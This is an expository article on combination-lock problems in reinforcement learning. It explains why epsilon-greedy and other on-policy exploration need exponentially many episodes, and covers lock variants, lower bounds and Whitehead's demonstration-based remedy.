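# Combination-lock problems in reinforcement learning: why on-policy exploration fails and what offline data must provide

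## Background: learning by trial and error from one's own behaviour

A lock with ten dials and ten digits on each has ten billion possible codes. If it clicks only when all ten dials are right, a failed attempt rules out only one code, and someone who does not know the right code will try half of them on average before the lock opens. If the lock clicked at every correct dial, they could open it within a hundred turns.

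Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a learner improves its decisions by acting, seeing what happens and collecting rewards. In some problems, the reward comes only after a long run of choices, and a single wrong choice forfeits it. Researchers use a small test case called a combination lock to study when a learner can solve such problems without trying every possible sequence of choices.

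Kakade (2003), in *On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning*, points out that a reinforcement learner is not given a training set, as a supervised learner is. What it finds out depends on the actions it takes, so it has no data about states it never visits.

### Markov decision processes, values and occupancy

The standard model is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of states, actions, a probability for each possible next state given the current state and action, and a reward for each state and action. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (Foster and Rakhlin, 2023) uses a version in which the learner acts in episodes. Each episode starts afresh from an initial state and lasts for a fixed number of actions, the horizon $H$. The number of states is $S$, and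 the number of actions available at each step is $A$.

For example, a robot can be in one of two states, a cold corridor or a warm room. It starts in the corridor and takes three actions, so $H = 3$. At each step it can stay where it is or try the door. Staying earns 0.1 in the corridor and 1 in the room, and trying the door earns nothing. Trying the door moves the robot from the corridor to the room half the time, and from the room to the corridor every time.

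A policy is a rule that gives, for each step and state, the probability of each action. The return is the sum of the rewards in an episode: a robot that never leaves the corridor has a return of 0.3. The value function $V^\pi_h(s)$ is the expected return from step $h$ onwards for a learner that is in state $s$ and follows policy $\pi$. The action-value function $Q^\pi_h(s,a)$ is the same expectation when the learner first takes action $a$ and follows $\pi$ only afterwards. A star in place of $\pi$ marks the values under the best possible policy, and these obey a recursion, the Bellman equation:

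$$Q^\star_h(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[r_h + \max_{a'} Q^\star_{h+1}(s_{h+1},a')\right]$$

Here $r_h$ is the reward at step $h$ and $s_{h+1}$ is the next state. Nothing follows the last step, so the calculation starts there and runs backwards. For the robot it gives these values of $Q^\star$:

| Step | Corridor, stay | Corridor, try door | Room, stay | Room, try door |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
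| 2 | 0.2 | 0.55 | 2 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0.65 | 1.275 | 3 | 0.55 |

Trying the door at step 2 is worth 0.55 because it gives an even chance of being in the room at step 3, which is worth 1, or in the corridor, which is worth 0.1. The best policy is to try the door at steps 1 and 2, stay in the room once there, and take the corridor's 0.1 at the last step if the door has not opened. Its value is 1.275.

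The table has $S \times A \times H = 12$ entries, whereas even this robot has $A^{SH} = 64$ deterministic policies. So a learner that already knew the MDP would never have to check the policies one by one, however long the horizon. Learning is hard because the learner starts without knowing the transition probabilities and rewards and has to discover them by acting.

The learner has one advantage over the person at the silent lock. As Foster and Rakhlin note, it observes the states and rewards along the way, so it gets more feedback than it would if each policy were a code and the return were the lock's only response. This lets it work out which of its actions deserve credit, though a given learner may not use the extra feedback.

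The occupancy of a policy, $d^\pi_h(s)$, is the probability that the policy is in state $s$ at step $h$. The robot is in the room at step 3 with probability 3/4 under the best policy, and 5/16 under a policy that picks between its two actions by tossing a coin. A policy's value is the sum of occupancy times expected reward over all states and steps, which is about 0.40 for the coin-tossing robot. Occupancies also determine how often a policy collects data in each state. Coverage, the usual measure of how well recorded data can replace exploration, is a ratio of occupancies.

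### Two ways of learning from reward

Q-learning keeps a table of guesses for $Q^\star$ and corrects one entry after every action. Suppose the learner takes action $a$ in state $s$, receives reward $r$ and lands in state $s'$. The update is

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[r + \max_b Q(s',b)\right]$$

where $\alpha$, the learning rate, lies between 0 and 1. (Many authors shrink the second term in the bracket by a discount factor; a fixed horizon makes that unnecessary, though the table then needs a separate entry for each step.) The bracket holds the new evidence: the reward just received plus the table's best guess at what the next state is worth. Give the robot a table of zeros and $\alpha = 0.5$. In some episode it is in the room at step 3 and stays, and the entry for that choice goes from 0 to 0.5. In a later episode it gets through the door at step 2. The reward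 for this is zero, but the bracket now contains 0.5, and the entry for trying the door rises to 0.25. News of a reward thus travels backwards, one step per visit. Until some reward has arrived there is no news, and a table of zeros stays a table of zeros.

A policy gradient method adjusts the policy directly. The policy has parameters $\theta$, often the weights of a neural network, and after an episode with return $G$ the simplest version of the method moves $\theta$ a small step in the direction

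$$G \sum_{h=1}^{H} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_h \mid s_h)$$

Each term of the sum is the change in the parameters that would make the action at step $h$ more probable, scaled by the return. Averaged over many episodes, this direction is the gradient of the expected return, which is why the method improves the policy. Suppose a single parameter sets the log-odds of trying the door from the corridor, the initial probability is 50%, and the step size is 0.1. If the door opens at the first attempt and the robot then stays in the room twice, the return is 2, and the probability of trying the door rises to about 52.5%. If the robot instead stays in the corridor three times, the return is 0.3, and the probability falls from 50% by a little over one percentage point. An episode with no reward leaves the parameters unchanged. Foster and Rakhlin call these methods the workhorse of deep reinforcement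 learning, which uses neural networks.

### Epsilon-greedy

Both methods need the learner to try a variety of actions. In a policy gradient method, this variety comes from the policy's own probabilities. Q-learning needs a separate rule for choosing actions. A common one, epsilon-greedy, takes the action currently estimated best with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and otherwise draws uniformly at random from all $A$ actions. Because the random draw can also pick the action estimated best, that action has a total probability of $1-\varepsilon+\varepsilon/A$, and every other action has probability $\varepsilon/A$ (Singh, Jaakkola and colleagues, 2000, *Convergence Results for Single-Step On-Policy Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms*). With two actions and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, these probabilities are 95% and 5%.

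The robot example shows why epsilon-greedy includes random actions. If the robot spends its first episode in the corridor, its table will have a value slightly above zero for staying and exactly zero for the door. A purely greedy robot would then always stay in the corridor, getting a reward of 0.3 per episode when it could get 1.275. An epsilon-greedy robot tries the door on one corridor step in twenty and soon finds the room.

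Epsilon-greedy is crude, but it has a guarantee for problems that are only one action long. Foster and Rakhlin prove that with a well-chosen $\varepsilon$, the total reward lost over $T$ rounds, compared with always taking the best action, grows roughly as $A^{1/3}T^{2/3}$, so the loss per round shrinks towards zero. Better methods exist, but epsilon-greedy still works in this setting. Its difficulties come from long horizons.

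### Three distinctions that are easy to confuse

**On-policy and off-policy updates.** Singh and colleagues split a learning algorithm into a learning policy, which chooses the actions, and an update rule, which turns experience into new estimates. An algorithm is off-policy when its updates can disregard how the learner picks its actions. Q-learning is the standard example because its update uses the value of the best next action, whether or not the learner takes it. SARSA is on-policy because it uses the value of the action the learner actually takes next. Suppose the robot has accurate estimates for step 3 and gets through the door at step 2. Q-learning assigns going through the door a value of 1, the value of staying in the room. SARSA with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ assigns it 0.95 on average, because the robot goes back out one time in twenty.

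The gap can change which action is best. In a three-state example from the same paper, one action is worth 75.8 and another 74.9 to a learner that never explores. When half of the learner's actions are exploratory, the first is worth 58.6 and the second 58.8. The basic policy gradient is also on-policy, because it averages over episodes from the current policy.

An online learner gathers new experience as it learns, while an offline learner must produce a policy using only a fixed set of recorded transitions. Offline learning is useful where mistakes are harmful. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the examples of a robot that cannot safely crash thousands of times and a medical system that cannot try arbitrary treatments. The textbook also describes the main danger, which is that the learned policy may choose actions that hardly appear in the data, so there is little evidence for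 its value estimates of those actions.

"Offline" and "off-policy" mean different things, though people often confuse them. According to the tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), an off-policy algorithm can in principle learn from a fixed dataset, but most still collect new data while they learn, and not all of them work well without it. "Batch" is even more ambiguous, since some authors use it for offline learning and others for learning in rounds with new data in between. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) avoids the word for this reason.

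The division of exploration methods into undirected and directed goes back to Thrun's *Efficient Exploration In Reinforcement Learning* (1992). Undirected exploration picks exploratory actions at random, without using any knowledge of what the learner has already explored. *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Gomrokchi and colleagues, 2021) lists three examples: random walks, choosing random actions at a fixed rate, and Boltzmann exploration, which gives higher-rated actions higher probabilities. Directed exploration uses some record of the learning process, such as a count of visits to each state, to steer towards what is unfamiliar. The lecture notes *Efficient Exploration* describe undirected methods as considering only the current state and directed methods as taking a more global view. Thrun and Moller wrote in the early 1990s that random actions tend to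 waste time in regions the agent knows well while other regions remain poorly explored.

An offline learner does no exploring, so only an online learner can be called directed or undirected. The familiar methods compare as follows:

| Method | Updates | Data | Exploration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning with epsilon-greedy | Off-policy | Online | Undirected |
| SARSA with epsilon-greedy | On-policy | Online | Undirected |
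| Basic policy gradient | On-policy | Online | Undirected |
| Q-learning with a bonus for rarely tried actions | Off-policy | Online | Directed |
| Q-learning on a fixed dataset | Off-policy | Offline | None |

The top row causes the most confusion because epsilon-greedy Q-learning is off-policy in its updates but still learns from data it collects itself. It visits only the states that its current greedy policy reaches, plus whatever a few random deviations add, and no update rule can extract information about a state that nobody has visited. On-policy exploration means exploration that comes only from randomness in or around the current policy, with no plan to reach untried states. Epsilon-greedy Q-learning, SARSA and the basic policy gradient all explore this way, and they struggle much more because of this shared source of data than because of the form of their updates.

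Undirected exploration can still be a reasonable choice in practice. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) notes that directed methods are hard to apply when states are high-dimensional, such as camera images, and that plain epsilon-greedy often does reasonably well there. Foster and Rakhlin devote most of a monograph to more sophisticated exploration methods, but acknowledge that it is unclear how much such methods matter in practice and in which domains.

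### Sample complexity and the horizon

Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, proved that the entries of a Q-learning table converge to the true values with probability 1 if the learner tries every action in every state infinitely often and lowers its learning rate at a suitable pace. Singh and colleagues showed that epsilon-greedy can meet the first condition and still become greedy in the limit if $\varepsilon$ falls in inverse proportion to the number of visits to a state. So epsilon-greedy Q-learning eventually finds the best policy in a finite MDP whose states the learner can keep revisiting. These results don't limit how long that takes, and a person who tries the codes of a ten-dial lock at random will also open it eventually, but perhaps only after a very long time. Kearns and Singh (2002), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, noted that, to the best of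 their knowledge, every earlier result for general MDPs was asymptotic, with no bound on the number of actions the learner would need.

Sample complexity is the amount of experience, measured in episodes or single actions, that a learner needs to meet a stated standard. A typical standard, used in the blog post *An Incomplete Theory for RL*, is to find a policy whose expected return is within a small margin of the best available, with probability at least 0.99. The important property is how sample complexity grows with the size of the problem ($S$, $A$ and $H$) and the precision of the standard.

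The main distinction is whether the number of episodes a learner needs grows polynomially or exponentially with the horizon $H$. With a simulator that plays a million episodes a second, a learner that needs $H^3$ episodes takes an eighth of a second at a horizon of 50 and one second at a horizon of 100. A learner that needs $2^H$ episodes takes about 36 years at a horizon of 50 and some 40 million billion years at a horizon of 100. A faster computer barely helps in the exponential case, since doubling its speed adds only one step to the horizon the learner can handle in the same time. Constants and the exact power of the polynomial matter much less than this distinction, at least when the other quantities are modest.

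A polynomial in $S$ can still be very large when the states are camera images or positions in Go. Kakade describes algorithms by Kearns, Mansour and Ng that avoid any dependence on $S$ but depend exponentially on the horizon, a trade-off he calls harsh. Combination locks are useful to theorists partly because they have few states, so a large state space cannot explain a learner's failure on one.

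## The combination lock and what makes it hard

In the standard combination lock, every episode starts in a good state $g_1$. Each later step $h$ has one good state $g_h$ and one dead state $d_h$. In $g_h$, the one correct action $a^\star_h$ leads to the next good state $g_{h+1}$, and the other $A-1$ actions lead to the dead state $d_{h+1}$. Every action in a dead state leads to the next dead state. Taking the correct action in the last good state, $g_H$, earns a reward of 1, and all other rewards are 0.

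The learner can see which state it is in, but at the start it does not know which actions are correct or which states are dead. Any of the $A^H$ possible action sequences could be the code.

Planning in a known lock is trivial: $Q^\star$ is 1 for the correct action in each good state and 0 for everything else. A policy earns the reward only if it picks the correct action $H$ times running, so its value is a product of $H$ probabilities:

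$$V^\pi = \prod_{h=1}^{H} \pi_h(a^\star_h \mid g_h)$$

For a policy that chooses uniformly at random, every factor is $1/A$ and the value is $A^{-H}$. This is 1 in 1,024 with two actions and ten steps, and $10^{-100}$ with ten actions and a hundred steps. *Kinematic State Abstraction and Provably Efficient Rich-Observation Reinforcement Learning* (Misra et al., 2019) reports experiments on a lock of the larger size and notes that $10^{100}$ exceeds the estimated number of elementary particles in the universe.

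The occupancy of each good state is the product of the factors for the steps before it. Uniform play on the ten-step lock with two actions reaches $g_5$ in one episode out of 16 and $g_{10}$ in one out of 512, so nearly all of its data comes from the first few positions and from dead states. It needs 1,024 episodes on average to earn its first reward, about twice as many as a person who never repeats a failed code. After 1,024 episodes, there is still a 37% chance that it has seen no reward.

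Definitions of the lock vary slightly, but the counting is the same. Foster and Rakhlin use a chain of $H+2$ states with two actions and a single terminal dead state. *The Horizon Threshold in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reward-Free Exploration* (2026) uses only two states, one good and one dead, which is possible because the correct action depends on the step.

### The key lock

Langford's encyclopedia entry on efficient exploration describes a version that looks easier, called the key lock. The states form a chain, and in each state one action leads to the next state. Any other action returns the learner to the start, where it can try again immediately. The learner is rewarded only for reaching the last state.

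Let $E_H$ be the average number of steps that uniform play needs to make $H$ correct choices in a row. It first needs a run of $H-1$, which takes $E_{H-1}$ steps, and then one more step. That step is correct with probability $1/A$, and otherwise everything starts over:

$$E_H = E_{H-1} + 1 + \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{A}\right)E_H, \qquad \text{so} \qquad E_H = A\,(E_{H-1} + 1)$$

With two actions and $E_0 = 0$, this gives 2, 6, 14, 30 steps for the first four values of $H$. In general it gives $2^{H+1}-2$, which is 2,046 steps for ten positions.

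Uniform play on the standard lock takes 1,024 episodes of ten actions, or 10,240 steps. The key lock is five times faster because a mistake at the first position wastes one action instead of a whole episode, but the number of steps still grows exponentially with $H$. The advantage disappears if the episode lasts exactly $H$ actions, because a learner that returns to the start has too few actions left to reach the reward, just as if it had entered a dead state.

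Langford uses the key lock to prove two results. The encyclopedia entry shows that epsilon-greedy can need on the order of $A^S$ exploratory actions. The lecture slides *Reinforcement Learning on MDPs* give a lower bound for every algorithm that is only polynomial, of order $TSA$, where $T$ is the horizon. Even an ideal learner has to try the actions in each state, and it may need many steps to return to that state for each trial. Whitehead, and then Koenig and Simmons, had already studied this contrast between exponential and polynomial exploration in the early 1990s, and the reading list *Reinforcement learning sample complexity analysis* credits Koenig and Simmons with a tight analysis for deterministic MDPs.

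### Taking the lock apart

The lock is hard because mistakes have serious consequences, the reward comes late, the code is arbitrary and the horizon is long. Changing one of these at a time shows how each contributes to the difficulty.

The table gives the average number of actions a learner needs to reach the reward in a ten-position lock if it chooses actions uniformly at random. In the last three rows, the learner can keep acting until it reaches the reward.

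| Effect of a wrong action | Two actions per state | Three actions per state |
|---|---|---|
| The episode is lost | 10,240 | 590,490 |
| Back to the start | 2,046 | 88,572 |
| Back one position | 110 | 6,108 |
| No movement | 20 | 30 |

If a wrong action has no effect, random play needs an average of $A$ tries per position, so a lock with a hundred positions takes only ten times as long as one with ten. If a wrong action moves the learner back one position, the difficulty depends on the number of actions. With two actions, steps forward and back are equally likely, and opening a lock with $H$ positions takes $H(H+1)$ steps on average. With three actions, steps back are twice as likely as steps forward, so the learner drifts towards the start and each extra position roughly doubles the average number of steps. A lock can therefore be exponentially hard even when no single mistake is final,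 provided that random play moves the learner back more often than forward.

If mistakes are fatal again but each correct action immediately earns a reward of $1/H$, uniform random play completes the code as rarely as before, but a learner gets useful feedback before completing it. With $H = 10$, the correct action in $g_1$ earns 0.1 and the other earns nothing, so Q-learning prefers the correct action once it has tried it. The learner then faces the same kind of choice in $g_2$. An epsilon-greedy learner that breaks ties at random can learn all ten positions in a few dozen episodes if $\varepsilon$ is small enough that random mistakes don't often end its episodes early.

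The code matters because a learner may be able to guess it. If "right" is correct in every state, a policy with one shared setting for all states needs at most $A$ guesses. A table with a separate entry for each state doesn't benefit from this pattern, because it can't apply what it learns in one state to the next. To prevent such lucky guesses, Misra and colleagues draw every correct action at random before learning starts.

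Because of these difficulties, the number of episodes needed to open the lock grows exponentially with its length. Epsilon-greedy handles a one-step lock well, because opening it takes a single correct action. Choosing actions uniformly at random opens a five-step lock with two actions per step in 32 episodes on average.

### Locks, trees and hidden states

The lock has far fewer states than a tree with one rewarded leaf, though people often picture it as such a tree. With two actions and ten steps, the tree has 1,023 branching points and 1,024 leaves, while the lock has 19 states. In both, only one of the 1,024 action sequences wins, so uniformly random play has the same chance of success.

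In the tree, a wrong move leads to a branch that looks the same as the right one, and the learner discovers the mistake only at the leaf. A failed attempt rules out only that leaf and leaves the others equally likely, so even a search that never repeats a leaf has to check about half of them on average. An algorithm that scales polynomially with the number of states does not help, because the number of states is exponential in the horizon.

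*PAC Reinforcement Learning with Rich Observations* (Krishnamurthy, Agarwal and Langford, 2016) treats any environment with deterministic transitions as a search tree whose nodes are labeled with states. In this view, the lock is also a tree with 1,024 leaves, but it has very few distinct labels because all the nodes that follow a mistake share one label at a given depth. A learner that reads the labels can therefore treat hundreds of failed branches as a single failure.

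In *Breaking the Capability Ceiling of LLM Post-Training by Reintroducing Markov States*, Yuan and Xie (2026) trained two small neural networks with deep Q-learning on a resetting lock with ten positions, where each step gives a reward of −1 until the agent reaches the goal. One network received the current state as input, and the other received the list of all its previous actions. The network that received the state learned the code within 30,000 steps, while the one that received the action list had still not reached the goal after 800,000.

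Both networks had enough information in principle, since the past actions determine the state. Uniformly random play would also reach the end of such a short lock many times in 800,000 steps, so the goal was not too rare to find. The second network probably struggled because it faced a tree of histories, where what it learned after one history did not carry over to others that ended in the same state. The step penalty may also have helped the first network by making actions look worse once it had tried them, which pushed it towards new ones. Language models that generate text one token at a time also face a tree of this sort.

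The other problem that resembles the lock has the same few states but hides them. In the version by Krishnamurthy and colleagues, each step has one good and one dead state, and the learner's observation shows only which step it has reached. The final reward is a coin flip that comes up 1 with probability $1/2 + \epsilon$ after the correct sequence and $1/2$ after any other. (This $\epsilon$ is a small gap in reward and has nothing to do with epsilon-greedy.)

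The learner sees the same observations until the last step whatever it does, so its only evidence is the final reward. Each complete sequence of actions therefore behaves like one arm of a bandit with $A^H$ arms, exactly one of which is slightly better than the rest. Any algorithm needs on the order of $A^H/\epsilon^2$ episodes to find that arm. Giving the learner a list of candidate value functions that includes the true one does not help, because the list has an entry for each of the $A^H$ codes and the learner still has to identify the right one.

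More varied observations do not necessarily help either. Jin, Kakade and colleagues (2020), in *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning of Undercomplete POMDPs*, build a lock with two good and two dead hidden states. (A POMDP is a partially observable MDP, one whose state the learner cannot see directly.) At every step before the last, the environment picks at random between the two good states or between the two dead ones. The observation shows which member of the pair it picked, but not which pair, so the learner sees only fair coin flips that are independent of its actions. Any algorithm needs on the order of $A^{H-1}$ episodes. The problem is just as hard when Jin and colleagues split one observation into four, which makes observations outnumber states. *Posterior Sampling-based Online Learning for Episodic POMDPs* (2023) compares the actions in this problem to "rotating dials", and like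 the ten-dial lock, the problem gives no feedback until the whole code is right.

Occasionally revealing the state makes a large difference to how hard a lock is. *When Is Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning Not Scary?* (2022) analyses a lock that reveals the state with a small probability $\alpha$ at each step and otherwise shows a dummy observation. The proof considers a learner with at most $1/(2\alpha H)$ episodes, which has a good chance of seeing only dummy observations and then can only guess. With $\alpha = 0.001$ and $H = 10$, the limit is 50 episodes, and the chance of seeing only dummies before the last step is about 64%. With more episodes, the learner starts to see the state, and this particular argument for guessing no longer applies.

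In the visible lock, the learner can tell after every step whether its action was correct. If the first action leads to $d_2$, every code that begins with this action is wrong, which eliminates 512 of the 1,024 codes. In the hidden-state lock, a failed episode eliminates at most one code. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) likewise notes that, in the plain lock, a learner that observes the jump to the dead chain can immediately discard many candidate policies.

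A learner that can recognise a dead state repeats the part of the code it already knows and guesses the next action. With two actions, a wrong guess uses up one episode but reveals the correct action. On average, five of the ten first guesses are wrong and the lock opens in the sixth episode. A learner that cannot recognise dead states can try both actions in each of the 19 states, which gives 38 state-action pairs. Every episode can include at least one new pair, so 38 episodes are enough.

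The table compares the three problems for two actions, ten steps and a noiseless reward. The last two columns give the average number of episodes up to and including the first reward. The careful learner is told which of the three problems it faces and detects dead states when they are observable.

| Problem | States | What a wrong action reveals | Uniform play | Careful learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
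| Visible lock | 19 | A dead state, at once | 1,024 | 6 |
| Hidden-state lock | 19 | Nothing until the end | 1,024 | 512.5 |
| Tree | 2,047 | A new state like any other | 1,024 | 512.5 |

Uniform play gets the same result in every row because it makes no use of the states it passes through. No learner could do much better in the bottom two rows, but in the top row the information is available from the first episode, and the learner fails because of how it explores. The gap between uniform play and the careful learner also grows quickly with the size of the lock. With ten actions and a hundred steps, the careful learner opens the visible lock after 450 failures on average. The visible lock is therefore the fair test of an exploration method, and *The Role of Environment Access in Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) can describe it as easy for learners that deliberately try new actions.

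### Harder locks

A learner only needs a table with a few dozen rows for the visible lock. Researchers have made the lock harder in three ways to test learners that use neural networks.

The first change replaces the state with a high-dimensional observation of it. *Provably efficient RL with Rich Observations via Latent State Decoding* (Du, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2019) includes experiments on a lock with four actions and three hidden states per step, two good and one dead. From a good state, one action leads to the first good state of the next step, another to the second, and the other two to the dead state. In the deterministic version, $2^H$ of the $4^H$ action sequences can earn a reward, so an agent choosing actions uniformly at random avoids the dead state with probability $2^{-H}$.

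In one version, the learner observes a string of $H+3$ bits, where three bits encode the state and the rest are coin flips. When the horizon $H$ is 50, each state can produce $2^{50}$ different strings, so a learner that kept a table with one row per string would almost never see the same row twice. Another version also adds random noise to the three bits that encode the state.

Unlike in the hidden-state setting, a rich observation contains the state, at least when there is no blurring. The learner only has to work out how to decode it, and how hard this is depends on what the learner knows beforehand. In the bit-string version, a linear function is enough. At the other extreme, *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* uses a lock that assigns observations to the good and dead chains at random. On a first visit, the learner cannot tell when it has left the path, and its only clue is whether the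 last step gives a reward with probability 3/4 or 1/2. *The Role of Environment Access* gives conditions under which learning a lock with rich observations again takes exponentially many samples.

*The Sample Complexity of Policy Learning with Mu-Resets* (2026) divides the horizon into $\sqrt{H}$ blocks of $\sqrt{H}$ steps and puts a combination lock in each block to show that even restarting from other states does not necessarily help.

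Misra and colleagues combined rich observations with misleading rewards in their "diabolical combination lock". This lock also has two good states and one dead state per step, but each good state has its own correct action, which leads to either of the next two good states with equal probability, so no fixed sequence of actions works reliably. In their lock with a hundred steps and ten actions, the two correct actions differ at about 90 steps, so a memorised sequence succeeds with probability at most $2^{-90}$. At each step, the learner has to identify its state from a vector of 128 numbers, made by adding noise to a code for the state and step and then rotating the result.

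A learner that falls off the path receives a misleading reward of 0.1 with probability one half. If Q-learning could see the hidden states, then after a few falls it would estimate a value of about 0.05 for wrong actions in the first state and still 0 for the correct one. An epsilon-greedy learner with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and ten actions would then choose the correct action 1% of the time, compared with 10% when all the estimates are equal. The estimate for the correct action can catch up, because a learner that stays on the path longer gets the same expected reward when it falls later. But on average that estimate cannot exceed the others until the learner has found the reward at the end.

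This lock has become a common test problem. *Representation Learning with Multi-Step Inverse Kinematics* (2023) uses a version that gives the 0.1 reward for every fall. Song, Zhou and colleagues (2023) use the lock in *Hybrid RL* to test learning from recorded data.

*PC-PG* (Agarwal, Henaff and colleagues, 2020) uses two such locks. The learner's first action determines which lock it enters, and in both locks nine of the ten actions at each step lead to a dead state. Each step along the correct path gives a reward of $-1/H$, while moving to a dead state gives zero. Until the learner has reached the end of a lock, the best option it has found is therefore to enter a dead state as early as possible. *DARLING* (2026) uses a variant that makes failure even more attractive, with a reward of $1/(8H)$ for entering the dead state and for every step spent there. A learner that fails immediately collects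 about 1/8 in total, compared with rewards of 1 at the end of the better lock and 0.25 at the end of the other.

In the version by Agarwal and colleagues, the two locks end in rewards of 5 and 2, and nothing at the entrance indicates which lock has the larger one, so opening one lock is not enough. A learner that has found the reward of 2 has a policy that works, and each further episode with that policy reinforces it. To find the 5, it has to give up a reliable reward and return to a lock where it has always failed.

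## Why epsilon-greedy needs exponentially many attempts

An epsilon-greedy Q-learner that starts from a table of zeros does no better on the visible lock than a learner that ignores the states altogether. The argument has three premises:

1. Until the learner has earned the reward once, all the entries in its table are equal.
2. It earns the reward only in an episode in which all $H$ of its actions are correct.
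3. Its random choices at different steps are independent.

The first premise holds because Q-learning leaves a table of zeros unchanged until a reward arrives. Until then, all $A$ actions tie for best, and a learner that breaks ties at random picks each one with probability

$$\frac{1-\varepsilon}{A} + \frac{\varepsilon}{A} = \frac{1}{A}$$

The chance of opening the lock over $H$ independent steps is $A^{-H}$ per episode, so reaching the first reward takes $A^H$ episodes on average, regardless of $\varepsilon$. With two actions and ten steps, that is 1,024 episodes.

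The learner observes when an action leads to a dead state, but the action earns zero reward and its value in the table is already zero, so the update changes nothing. A careful learner can use the same observations to open the lock in six episodes.

When the learner gets its first reward, it is only about halfway through learning. That reward raises only the entry for the last correct action. To raise the entry before that, the learner has to get the first nine actions right again by chance, which takes another 512 episodes on average. The next entry takes 256, and so on, so the greedy policy is correct at every position after about 2,046 episodes. A learner that replays its first successful episode backwards, from the last step to the first, avoids the extra episodes after the first reward, but it still has to find that reward by chance.

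### The lower bound for Q-learning

*Is Q-learning Provably Efficient?* (Jin et al., 2018) uses a lock to derive a lower bound on the regret of epsilon-greedy Q-learning. Regret is the total expected reward a learner loses compared with the best policy.

Every episode of their lock starts in state $s^\star$. During the first $H/2$ steps, action $a^\star$ keeps the learner there, and any other action sends it to a random one of the other $S-1$ states. From those states, every action leads to another random state outside $s^\star$, so the learner can't return. After step $H/2$, the state stays fixed, and the learner receives a reward of 1 each time it takes $a^\star$ in $s^\star$ and nothing in any other state.

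The best policy takes $a^\star$ throughout and earns $H/2$. A learner whose table starts at zero changes no entry until it gets through the first half without a mistake, which happens with probability at most $A^{-H/2}$ per episode. Until then, it earns $H/2$ less than the best policy in every episode. With two actions and $H = 20$, it earns 10 less in each of roughly the first thousand episodes.

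The exponent is $H/2$ instead of $H$ only because the second half of the episode is for collecting the reward. A failed episode therefore loses half of the largest return that $H$ steps could give, whereas in the standard lock it loses 1. Jin and colleagues state the result as a regret of order $\min(T, A^{H/2})$, where $T$ is the total number of steps, so the learner loses a constant fraction of the available reward until $T$ is exponentially large. The same proof covers SARSA, whose value estimates also stay at zero until it finds a reward. It does not cover Q-learning with a bonus for rarely tried actions, for which the same paper proves a polynomial bound.

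The proof doesn't specify how the learner breaks ties, but the lower bound depends on it. Suppose the learner always takes the first action on its list when the estimates are equal. If the first action is correct at every position, a learner with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ opens a ten-step, two-action lock in fewer than two episodes on average. If the first action is correct at five positions and wrong at five, the chance of opening the lock in each episode is $0.95^5 \times 0.05^5$, or about 1 in 4 million. The lower bound therefore needs random tie-breaking, or a code chosen without regard to the learner's list.

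### How greed makes things worse

Uniform play is not the worst case. If the estimates favour a wrong action at every position, the learner takes each correct action only as a random deviation, with probability $\varepsilon/A$, and its chance of opening the lock is

$$\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{A}\right)^H$$

For $\varepsilon = 0.1$, $A = 2$ and $H = 10$, this probability is about $10^{-13}$. At a million episodes a second, this learner would need about four months on average to open the lock, while uniform play would need about a millisecond. Raising $\varepsilon$ helps, but even $\varepsilon = 1$ only matches uniform play, and the learner then makes no use of what it has learned. Liu and Brunskill (2018) argue in *When Simple Exploration is Sample Efficient* that greedy actions in combination locks undo productive exploration for a very long time, so epsilon-greedy is likely to do worse than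 random play whatever the value of $\varepsilon$.

A small reward for failure is enough to put a learner in this position. *Guarantees for Epsilon-Greedy Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (Dann, Mansour and colleagues, 2022) constructs a lock with such a reward. With ten positions, a wrong action gives a reward of 1/80, and so does every later step in the dead chain. Correct actions give no reward until the last one, which gives a reward of 1 with probability 3/8. The expected total reward is 0.375 for opening the lock and 0.125 for failing at the first position.

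The construction helps the learner by giving it one initial sample of every action in every state, including the last correct action. But with probability 5/8, the sample of that last action has a reward of 0. The learner then estimates that the correct first action is worth 0.1125 and the wrong one 0.125, and it rates the wrong action higher by the same 1/80 at every later position. To correct this one misjudged reward, it must take the last correct action again, which requires choosing the action it rates lower at all ten positions. The waiting time is again about $10^{13}$ episodes.

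So the argument for failure does not require equal estimates. Epsilon-greedy needs $A^H$ attempts when the estimates are equal, and up to $(A/\varepsilon)^H$ when they favour wrong actions. To avoid needing exponentially many attempts, the learner needs estimates that favour actions it has not tried.

### An early dispute about initial values

In 1991, Whitehead analysed Q-learning with a Q-table initialised to zero, on problems where the only reward is for reaching a goal. The learner can reverse every move, so the state spaces have no dead states. Until its first success, the learner walks at random. Among random moves that change the distance to the goal, let $P_+$ be the probability of moving away and $P_-$ the probability of moving closer. If $P_+$ is above one half, the expected search time grows exponentially with the depth of the state space, with base $P_+/P_-$.

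Even a slight imbalance makes search time grow exponentially with depth. At $P_+ = 0.55$ the base is 1.22, so ten more levels of depth multiply the search time by about seven. Whitehead thought that such imbalances were common in practice. He wrote that a robot fitting engine parts together at random is much more likely to do something useless or harmful than to make progress.

His remedy was "learning by watching", in which the learner observes another agent's states, actions and rewards and updates its own table as if the experience were its own. Watching $n$ equally unskilled agents reduces the search time only in proportion to $1/n$, so cancelling an exponential would take exponentially many of them. With one skilled agent to watch, however, a learner that abandons hopeless attempts and starts again needs time proportional only to the length of the best path.

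On the ten-step lock, the first demonstration raises the Q-value of the last correct action, the second raises the Q-value of the action before it, and after ten demonstrations the greedy policy opens the lock. Q-learning can learn this without exploring because it is off-policy.

Whitehead's other remedy was a critic that comments on individual actions. Even if the critic comments only occasionally, the search time falls to at most linear in the number of states. The second premise no longer holds, because the learner can get feedback before it completes the path.

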